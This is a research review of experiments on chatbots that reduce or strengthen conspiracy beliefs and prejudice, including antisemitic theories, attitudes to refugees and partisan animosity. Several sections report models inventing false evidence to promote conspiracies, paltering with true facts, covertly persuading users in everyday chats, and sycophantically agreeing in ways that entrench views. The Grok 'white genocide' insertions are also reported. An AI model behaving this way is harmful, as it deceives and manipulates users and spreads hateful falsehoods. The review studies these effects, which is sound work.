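If the method depends on evidence, it should be weaker when little is available. New conspiracy theories often spread in the days after a shocking event, before much is known. For instance, some blamed Israel for the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment within days of Kirk's killing and of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. The chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points more than an unrelated chat in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, about half the usual effect. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of the available facts. In the Kirk experiment, it made no difference to support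 for political violence, which was already low.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb and colleagues applied the method to the six antisemitic theories, which include the running example. Their participants were 1,224 paid volunteers, all American adults who had rated at least one of the theories above 50 out of 100. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report, which lists no funding source. Three of its six authors also wrote the 2024 paper.

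Each person explained the theory they had rated highest and gave their evidence for it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The second, the control group, chatted with Claude about working from home. The third, the label-only group, had the same chat about working from home and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

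In the first group, Claude's instructions called for almost purely evidence-led engagement. Claude was given the theory and the participant's rating, and told to make the strongest case it could in simple language, without flattery. It was also told to focus on facts instead of scolding, and not to assume that a firm argument would alienate people.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more in this group than in the control group (confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7). That is close to the results for conspiracy theories in general, which suggests that evidence can weaken belief in a theory even when centuries of religious and ethnic hostility lie behind it. The pattern was the same for each of the six theories.

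A chatbot that adapts its answer has an advantage over a leaflet because the participants gave too many different reasons for one standard rebuttal to cover. Of the distinct claims that people made to support the conspiracy theory that Jews control governments and the media, 44 per cent came from only one person each. The figure was 60 per cent for the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other groups.

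#### What the label did by itself

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.26 points more than the label alone did. The total fall was 13.1 points, so the label accounts for about 4 points, a little under a third. This estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points if the three groups were about the same size.

This is some of the best evidence available on condemnation, and it suggests that telling people their belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory does not, on average, make them believe it more. But seeing this label is only roughly like being condemned by a chatbot. Participants saw the message after a chat about working from home and could not reply to it. A user who types the running example and reads "That is an antisemitic conspiracy theory" has just confided in the chatbot that condemns them, so they may take the reply more seriously than a notice, or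 resent it more. The message also warned about conspiracy theories in general, whereas a condemning chatbot would probably mention the harm to Jews.

The two groups also differed in what they discussed. People in the debunking group spent several turns discussing their theory with an attentive partner, while people in the label-only condition discussed remote work. That attention could account for some of the 9 points, although the poor results of the version without facts in the earlier experiment suggest that it accounts for little.

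Rabb and colleagues also use the label to argue that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The label made the aim of the study obvious, yet it had far less effect than the conversation. The reasoning is good but doesn't entirely settle the matter, because a person may feel obliged to concede something after a courteous argument with a well-informed partner, whereas a short notice creates no such obligation.

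#### Feelings about Jews

Across the whole sample, favourability rose only 0.95 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, which is consistent with no effect.

One reason is that most of these people had not reported disliking Jews. Only 266 of the 1,224, about a fifth, had rated Jews below 50. Among those 266, the conversation raised favourability by 7.33 points compared with the control group and by 6.07 compared with the label. That gain over the control group, in a fifth of the sample, adds only about 1.6 points to the overall average, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

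Claude was instructed to argue against a belief, not to make anyone like Jews more, so the gain suggests that the theories help to sustain the dislike and are not simply excuses for it. The gain was modest in absolute terms. Rabb and colleagues describe it as a 25 per cent increase, which implies that these people began with an average rating of about 29. Adding 7 points would leave them at about 37, still well on the unfavourable side.

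The conversation changed beliefs less among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall, and among those who rated Jews least favourably. A user who volunteers such a theory to a chatbot may well resemble these people more than the average participant.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) offers some evidence that a chatbot's arguments can backfire rather than just persuade less. In the study, 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political stance. From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. They call their findings exploratory, and a reading of transcripts is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

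#### A month later

The researchers invited all participants back 35 to 44 days after the experiment, and 896 returned. In the debunking group, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Belief at the follow-up was therefore 12.0 points lower than before the conversation, which is 80 per cent of the immediate fall of 14.9 points. In their main analysis, however, the researchers estimated that 49 per cent of the effect remained.

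The 80 per cent figure compares the debunking group only with its own starting point. Rabb and colleagues report that belief in the control group also fell over the month, as unusually high ratings tend to, so the figure includes some change that would have happened without the chatbot. If, to use invented figures, the control group's average was 81 straight after the experiment and 76 a month later, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from about 14 points to about 6, even though belief in the debunking group had hardly recovered.

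The 49 per cent comes from comparing individuals. If two people started with the same level of belief and one person's fell by 10 points more on the day, they were about 5 points apart a month later. Costello and colleagues, who used the same calculation in their study of the Trump and Kirk shootings, explain that it measures how well immediate changes persist, whatever caused them. It is not an estimate of the chatbot's effect. Some immediate changes are just noise, as when a person sets a slider at 80 and ten minutes later at 72 without having changed their mind. Noise doesn't persist, so it lowers the figure.

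The most direct test is to compare the groups' ratings at the follow-up. Rabb and colleagues did this as an additional analysis and found that the debunking conversation still had a significant effect on belief. Among people who started out unfavourable, the comparison of individuals suggested that 53 per cent of the gain in favourability survived, but the direct test found no significant effect. So the change in belief probably lasts at least a month, but the evidence that the change in feeling lasts is weak.

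### Attitudes to refugees and immigrants

Evidence can contradict the claims in a conspiracy theory, but someone who dislikes refugees may not hold any single false belief that a chatbot could correct.

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of chatbot conversation in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*. In the debunking version, the chatbot asked about people's concerns and answered them with facts. In the interview, it asked open questions and reflected people's answers back without offering facts or counterarguments. In the empathy version, it invited people to consider what refugees feel. In the role play, people imagined being refugees leaving home or arriving at a border, and described their thoughts. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

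The researchers ran this experiment with 554 people in the United Kingdom and 250 in Kenya, which hosts one of the world's largest refugee populations. The table shows how much each conversation raised willingness to support refugees, in points out of 100, compared with the chat about pets.

| Conversation | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking | 1.1 (not significant) | 6.9 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 5.5 |
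| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Role play | 9.7 | 12.6 |

In the United Kingdom, role play clearly worked best on this measure, while debunking, interview and empathy did not differ significantly from one another. The study therefore doesn't show that asking questions works better than giving facts. The researchers also gave some people a flyer of facts about refugees without any conversation. Role play was the only version that raised support for refugees significantly more than the flyer did in either country.

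None of the four conversations changed people's general perceptions of refugees, such as how threatening refugees seemed, which was the study's closest outcome to prejudice. Role play seems to have made people more willing to help refugees without changing their opinion of them.

The weak result for debunking is compatible with the findings on antisemitic theories, because the two experiments tested different things. Rabb and colleagues included only people who held a particular false belief, and measured that belief. Bashardoust and colleagues included people with all kinds of views, although the British sample leaned slightly left, and measured their willingness to help. Many participants in this second study may have had no false belief to correct. The refugee study also used gpt-oss 20b, a small model that anyone can download, which may have produced weaker arguments than a leading model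 would have.

A third experiment, with another 554 people in the United Kingdom, included a follow-up after two weeks. Role play raised support for refugees by 7.7 points immediately. Two weeks later the estimate was 5.9 points, but it was no longer statistically significant, and neither was any other result. The study may have been too small to detect a lasting effect of that size.

Role play seems hard for a chatbot to use in reply to a hostile remark. The study's participants had agreed to take part, and the exercise took twelve rounds. If a user complained about refugees and the chatbot replied by asking them to imagine fleeing across a border, they could reasonably feel manipulated or lectured.

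Another way to reduce prejudice is to change where people draw the line between "us" and "them". Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 non-Latino white Americans talk to GPT-4o for five rounds. For some, the model argued that immigrants from Latin America and other residents of the United States form a single group with a common future. For others, it argued that immigrants can be fully American while keeping their own identity. A third group heard that the two populations are separate and hard to reconcile, and a control group discussed technology.

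Both inclusive conversations made people less inclined to see the immigrants as a separate group (d = 0.32 and 0.29). The argument for a double identity also made people more likely to see the immigrants as having one (d = 0.39). The divisive conversation changed none of these views compared with the control group.

The changes hardly extended to behaviour. Neither inclusive conversation significantly raised people's belief in the value of diversity or their willingness to give money and goods. People who received the argument for a common identity were more willing to take political action for immigrants (d = 0.24), but the overall test across the four groups was not significant, so this could be a chance result. The researchers also invited people to leave an email address to hear from three organisations that help immigrants. People signed up for an average of 0.26 of the three, and the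 conversations made no detectable difference.

The way participants were excluded is another reason for caution about the positive results. After the conversation, the researchers asked people what the chatbot had mainly talked about, and planned to exclude anyone who answered wrongly. In the common-identity group, 65 per cent answered wrongly, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. The researchers checked that the chatbot had followed its instructions, then relaxed the rule for the common-identity group. Even then, they excluded about a third of that group and a quarter of the double-identity group. People who misunderstood or ignored the argument were probably more likely to be excluded, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. Some of the results were different under the original rule, including the one on the value of diversity, which became significant.

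### Chatbots that speak for another group

Psychologists have long found that contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice, but many people avoid such contact. A chatbot can play a member of the other group instead. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Democrats and Republicans in five studies with 3,960 people. Dislike of a political party is different from ethnic or religious prejudice, but these studies are larger and more careful than any similar work on those prejudices.

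The first study measured how much people wanted to avoid talking with political opponents. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and time spent reflecting on their own death. On average, they were willing to reflect for 9.7 minutes to avoid a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a chatbot that represented one.

In another study, Democrats who had spent ten minutes talking to a "Republican" chatbot about the environment rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. Five minutes with a chatbot from the other side also raised the share of people who chose to talk to a real opponent instead of reflecting on death, from 61 per cent in the control group to 67 per cent.

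Most of the increase in warmth soon disappeared. In the last study, which included 1,104 Democrats, warmth rose by 9.8 points immediately after a five-minute conversation, but a week later the increase was 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. In a different analysis, based on how people ranked relative to one another, about a fifth of the effect remained. Reductions in belief in antisemitic theories held up much better over a longer period, which fits the general pattern that arguments change beliefs more durably than they change feelings.

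The content of the conversations again seemed to matter more than their tone. The partisan chatbots differed from the one that debated pets mainly in saying things people didn't expect from the other side. Their portrayals were not especially accurate. The "Republican" chatbot expressed less concern about the environment than real Republicans do, but Democrats' guesses were even further off, so they still learned something. The same approach would be riskier with an ethnic or religious group. A chatbot that claimed to speak for Jews would have to present one set of views for people who disagree about a great deal, and any caricature could confirm the user's prejudice.

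In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that risk by basing a chatbot on a recorded discussion among three Chinese students in Japan. Small groups of Japanese students then planned a joint project with either the chatbot or a document containing the same material. Attitudes to Chinese people improved in both conditions. Anxiety about contact with them fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and by 0.34 with the document, but with only 17 participants this difference was not significant. One student said it was easier to talk to something that would not be hurt by an inappropriate remark. Some chatbot users found it hard to picture the individual students behind it, while readers of the document could imagine them as real people.

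### Getting people to listen

Researchers paid participants in all of these experiments to stay and talk, but a public chatbot cannot pay its users. Rabb and colleagues therefore call user engagement a central challenge, and warn that some people may see the debunking as part of the conspiracy. They suggest being open about the chatbot's aims and instructions.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers made a chatbot seem politically biased before it challenged people's misconceptions. Participants given the stronger version of this treatment found the chatbot less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). If users believe that a company's chatbot is biased on immigration policy, the chatbot may be less able to persuade them that a theory about Jews is false.

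Opportunities to persuade may also be rare. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as after a single open conversation on the subject (0.36). The researchers concluded that chatbots persuade well once such a conversation begins, but that these conversations seldom arise naturally. A user who types the running example has already started one, but the many people who believe it and never mention it to a chatbot would be much harder to reach.

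## Experiments in which AI strengthens beliefs

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the chatbot to argue for the side that the evidence supports. Other researchers have told chatbots to argue for false claims or to agree with whatever the user already thinks.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

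The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a participant's theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, so the model was about equally persuasive in both directions. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results (a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9). Safety training made little difference because the model agreed to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations.

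Large changes in belief more often favoured the truth, which the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up more completely.

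People rated the chatbot that misled them more favorably than the one that argued against the theory. They said its arguments were stronger and gave them more new information, and they found it less adversarial and no more biased. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore not detect the problem.

Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot, which had the transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The chatbot's arguments raised this to 99 per cent, and the correction lowered it to 10 per cent. These corrections came within minutes, and people gave their ratings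 immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether a correction works weeks after someone has been misled.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by about as much as before (11.0 points), but it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect, mostly by paltering, which means choosing true statements that suggest a false conclusion. In the running example, a chatbot could palter by listing Jewish film executives and leaving out all the others.

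In the fourth experiment, the researchers used four leading models of the time and again let them invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
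| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this use. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive.

People in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share who would publish a post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, so a misleading chatbot may spread a theory less than the change in its users' beliefs would suggest.

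All of these participants started out unsure, whereas the user in the running example states the theory as a fact. Someone who is already 95 per cent confident can't become much more confident, although they might become more willing to act on the belief. Costello and colleagues suggest future research on entrenching people who already believe.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Many people may meet a chatbot that goes along with what they say, though few ask one to talk them into a prejudice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots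 and regarded them as unbiased, but regarded the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

The researchers also found that the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts accounted for the changes in extremity and certainty, while its approval of the user accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. If that is right, a chatbot can be friendly to a prejudiced user without strengthening the prejudice, as long as it doesn't choose its facts to suit the user.

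Agreement has similar effects in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In one of these experiments, described in a 2025 version of the paper, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives.

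According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, the researchers said this happened because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The same omission could do harm when a user blames a quarrel with a neighbour on the neighbour's religion, though these experiments didn't test prejudice.

Other studies have found no such strengthening. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told GPT-4 either to strengthen or to weaken the views of 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. When told to weaken their views, it made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make people more confident. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which covered 4,088 conversations about policy with six models, found almost no change in the average gap between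 Democrats and Republicans.

Some of the disagreement may come from differing uses of the word "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used it for agreeing with factual errors, supporting people's political opinions and endorsing their conduct in personal conflicts. A chatbot told to strengthen a view may also behave differently from one told to please the user. Agreement can entrench political opinions but doesn't always, and there is no good estimate of how much it entrenches hateful ones.

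### How agreement becomes evidence

A user may treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence that their belief is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the running example is true, and assumes that a chatbot would agree with 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the chatbot's agreement multiplies the odds by four (80 ÷ 20), raising the user's confidence to 80 per cent. If they rephrase the claim, get agreement again and count this as fresh evidence, their confidence rises to 94 per cent.

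But if the chatbot agrees with everything, it is just as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. Its agreement then provides no evidence, and the user should still be at 50 per cent. The user has calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot assesses claims independently. This mistake is easy to make if, as Rathje and colleagues found, people see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

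United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a sycophantic AI can draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusion. The user suggests a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. The model shows that such a spiral is possible but not how often it happens.

Selective evidence works in a similar way. Suppose twelve facts bear on whether a group secretly runs the media, and three seem to support the idea while nine count against it. A chatbot that mentions only the three says nothing false, but a user who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that all the evidence supports the idea, and may become more confident because they have now "looked into it".

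### Frequent flattery, no detectable effect

The best evidence that flattery itself may matter little comes from an experiment with spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of these two views or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views instead.

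The chatbot that argued "not far enough" moved opinion 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group, and the one that argued "too far" moved it 0.38 points the other way. The chatbot with no assigned position moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A model can therefore shift opinions even without instructions to persuade.

The researchers judged that the model had been sycophantic in about nine in ten conversations. They detected no association between sycophancy and changes in opinion. Sycophancy also didn't push people on opposite sides further apart, as it should have if it were entrenching their views. But when the model was sycophantic, people felt more agreed with, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

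This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, which left little to compare with. The data are consistent with an effect of up to about half a point in either direction. Half a point is larger than the effect of the whole conversation with the chatbot that had no position. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random.

They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it softened its disagreement so much that it hardly challenged the user, even when it argued for the opposite view. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbots also took the user's side on the facts. The two results are consistent if the facts a chatbot presents affect opinions more than its manner does.

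### Persuasive facts and false ones

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions the researchers tested. Giving the model personal information about the user, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

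A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change. These effects are large for political persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one release of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

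The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model pushed to produce more facts begins to run out of good ones.

A chatbot that answers prejudice with evidence therefore has little to gain from making many claims. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that debunking worked just as well when the model gave short replies, and the third experiment on promoting conspiracies showed that insisting on accuracy weakened debunking only a little. An error would be particularly damaging in reply to the running example, because a user who caught the chatbot inventing a fact about Jewish influence could take the invention as proof of a cover-up.

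### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. A company could also use subtler methods, like the covert arguments about universal basic income that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

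To illustrate the results, the researchers treated one survey question as an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. A single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject come up more often. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Among users who did, the estimated effect of these passing remarks in chats about other subjects was only about a fifth of that of the sustained argument in the open conversation.

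Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to influence users would probably persuade more of them, but its attempts would also be easier to detect.

These results are reassuring about chatbots that bring politics into conversations about other things. But the user in the running example raised the subject, so the 21-point result is the better guide to the effect a chatbot arguing for the wrong side could have, even though it concerns a policy that many people have no firm view on.

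### Engaging without strengthening the belief

The main danger in engaging a prejudiced user is in which claims the chatbot supports and which facts it leaves out. Three of the four models in the last conspiracy experiment readily argued for a theory when instructed to. If the user in the running example then asks for "the strongest case that it's true", they would be getting a similar argument from a source they may regard as neutral.

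Answering an innocent-looking request can have the same result. If a user asks for a list of Jewish studio heads, giving an accurate list without context would be paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A safer answer would also say who else runs the studios and how they compete, which weakens the inference that Jews control Hollywood.

A chatbot could instead try to stay neutral by summarising the case for and against the theory. No published experiment seems to have tested such a summary of a hateful claim. Rabb and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued against antisemitic theories, and research on presenting both sides has used other topics.

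In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced version did, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Every participant had one of these two conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how the balanced version by itself affected opinions.

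Hearing both sides can help people judge facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about Covid-19 better after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from a single AI consultant. In a debate, though, each side can attack the other's arguments, whereas a summary that lists points for and against may make a bad argument seem equal to a good one.

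People who believe conspiracy theories may like that format for the wrong reason. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that offered four mainstream articles on climate change and four that disputed the mainstream view, some of them openly conspiratorial. In their main study, 177 Americans with either strong or weak conspiracy beliefs tried it. Both groups responded well, and the strong believers liked it more. The researchers asked participants what they thought of the chatbot but did not ask whether it had changed their beliefs.

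The researchers suspect that believers saw the chatbot as fair because it treated their views as equal to mainstream science, according to PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*. Dubey told the site that this raises the question of whether balance is always desirable. Treating a hateful claim this way could legitimise it as well as win the believer's trust.

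In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results and found that their attitudes moved towards the AI summary's position, even though nobody argued with them. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page. A chatbot that opened with the case for the running example might therefore influence people who stop reading before the case against it.

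*MODS* (2025), a system that summarises both sides of a debatable question, is meant only for questions with equally valid opposing perspectives. Its developers give "Is the earth flat?" as an example of a question for which a balanced summary could create misinformation. The running example also lacks equally valid opposing perspectives, because an honest list of points in its favour would contain little beyond the number of Jewish executives.

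## Experiments on social norms, rebuke and counterspeech

Condemnation gives the user no argument against the claim. The usual explanation for any effect it has is that people learn from it what others will accept. Psychologists call such shared expectations social norms, and distinguish what most people do from what most people approve of. A user who reads "That is an antisemitic conspiracy theory" learns that somebody disapproves, and may stop repeating the theory while still believing it.

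A rebuke that only leads people to hide their prejudice could still help those under attack, who would hear less abuse. But this possibility makes the research hard to interpret, because a lower prejudice score after a rebuke may only mean that the person has become more guarded when answering questionnaires.

### What other people seem to accept

In *Condemning and condoning racism*, Blanchard, Crandall and colleagues (1994) had students hear someone else condemn or condone racism before they gave their own views. Students who had heard racism condemned expressed more strongly anti-racist opinions than those who had heard it condoned. Hearing it condemned may have strengthened these opinions, or hearing it condoned may have weakened them, so the experiment also suggests that validating prejudice could do harm.

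Crandall, Eshleman and O'Brien's *Social Norms and the Expression and Suppression of Prejudice* (2002) reports seven studies with 1,504 people. It compares how acceptable people thought it was to express prejudice against each of 105 groups with how much prejudice people expressed against that group. The two were almost perfectly correlated (0.96, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't prove that norms cause prejudice, because people may approve of hostility to some of the groups, such as rapists, for the same reasons that they feel it.

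Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin compared people's private and public choices in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 American election, they recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win, and offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. A little over half accepted when the choice was anonymous, but only about a third did when they thought someone might find out. This gap disappeared in another group, which the researchers had told beforehand that Trump was sure to win their state.

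Learning that Trump was popular locally made people more willing to act on their hostility to immigrants where others might see. It doesn't seem to have made them more hostile, because anonymous donations did not rise. The validating reply to the running example, "A lot of people are starting to ask who is really in charge", could also make the user more willing to act on their prejudice where others might see, because it presents the view as common.

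Some people hardly respond to norms of tolerance. *I won't listen if I think we're losing our way* (Bouguettaya, Vergani and colleagues, 2023) studied 388 American voters. Some read a statement by an American freight worker who called a ban on immigration from mainly Muslim countries un-American, some read a statement by an Iraqi refugee who supported the ban, some read both, and the rest read a statement about driving licences.

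The researchers also measured right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to authority and to be hostile to people who defy convention. Among people who scored low on it, the group that needed the message least, the freight worker's statement reduced prejudice against Muslims compared with the statement about licences. People who scored high were about equally prejudiced whatever they read, although the researchers had expected the pair of contrasting statements to work especially well on them.

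### Confronting a person directly

A norm message is usually addressed to everyone, whereas in a confrontation one person tells another that something they have just said or done is prejudiced. Kroeper (2020) explains the theory behind confrontation in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*. People who want to be fair feel guilty when they notice they have acted unfairly, and they watch themselves more closely afterwards. Often they don't notice, and a confrontation points it out.

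Czopp, Monteith and Mark tested how people react when someone objects to their stereotyping in *Standing Up for a Change* (2006). Participants saw photographs with short descriptions and guessed something about each person. For example, a photograph of a black man came with a sentence saying he could be found behind bars. Many people would guess that he was a criminal, though he could also be a bartender. Someone then objected to the participant's stereotyped guesses. The researchers varied the hostility of the objection in one experiment and the race of the objector in another.

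The objection made participants feel bad about themselves. It also made them dislike the person who raised it, especially if that person was hostile. But they gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards, regardless of who objected or how harshly. In a third experiment, participants also reported less prejudiced attitudes. Monteith later wrote that people who object do suffer socially, but that this does not interfere at all with the reduction in bias.

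In *The endurance of interpersonal confrontations* (2018), Chaney and Sanchez found that white students used fewer negative stereotypes seven days after being confronted about prejudice, and that guilt and continued brooding accounted for the effect. They tested two groups of about 100 students, according to Rutgers University's *Don't let racist comments pass this holiday season, Rutgers psychologists say*. Chaney, O'Dea and Pereira-Jorge replicated the one-week result in *From confronted to confronter?* (2025), and found that the bad feeling and brooding lasted for up to a month. The students also became more likely to say they would confront other people's prejudice.

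Rebuking someone for stereotyping one group may also reduce their prejudice against others. UCLA Anderson Review describes three studies in which white participants who were reprimanded for using a stereotype of black people later used fewer stereotypes of Latinos and women.

Wood and colleagues combined the results of experiments on confronting prejudice in *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (2025). Confrontation reduced bias to a similar extent whether it was direct or indirect, public or private, according to Simply Psychology's article of the same name. Wood and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, but the effect remained significant after they corrected for this.

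Most of these experiments confront people about a slip, such as guessing "criminal" too quickly. People can agree that such a guess was unfair without giving up any conviction, but the user in the running example is stating something they think is true. Kroeper points out that a person may deny that a remark was prejudiced, or admit that it was and think it justified, and that the rebuke might then produce anger instead of guilt. Kroeper adds that earlier experiments took place in settings where most people disapprove of prejudice, which gave confrontation its best chance of working.

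Kroeper tested confrontation in less favourable conditions by varying how acceptable students at Indiana University believed prejudice against a particular group to be. In the first study, 1,591 students predicted how they would react to being confronted. They expected to feel less guilty and more hostile if the prejudice was widely acceptable. In two further studies, with 393 and 318 students, Kroeper had someone confront some of the students. The students who were confronted felt guiltier than the others and then used fewer stereotypes, however acceptable they believed the prejudice to be.

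People may therefore overestimate how often a rebuke backfires. Developers who avoid condemnation because they expect it to anger users could be making the same mistake as the students in the first study. But a student who learns that a prejudice is common on campus is very different from a user who has believed for years that Jews control the world's governments.

### Anti-prejudice messages that may backfire

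The best-known evidence that antiprejudice messages can backfire comes from two small experiments in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht, 2011). The experiments drew on self-determination theory, which holds that people stick to a goal better when they feel they have chosen it than when someone pressures them into it.

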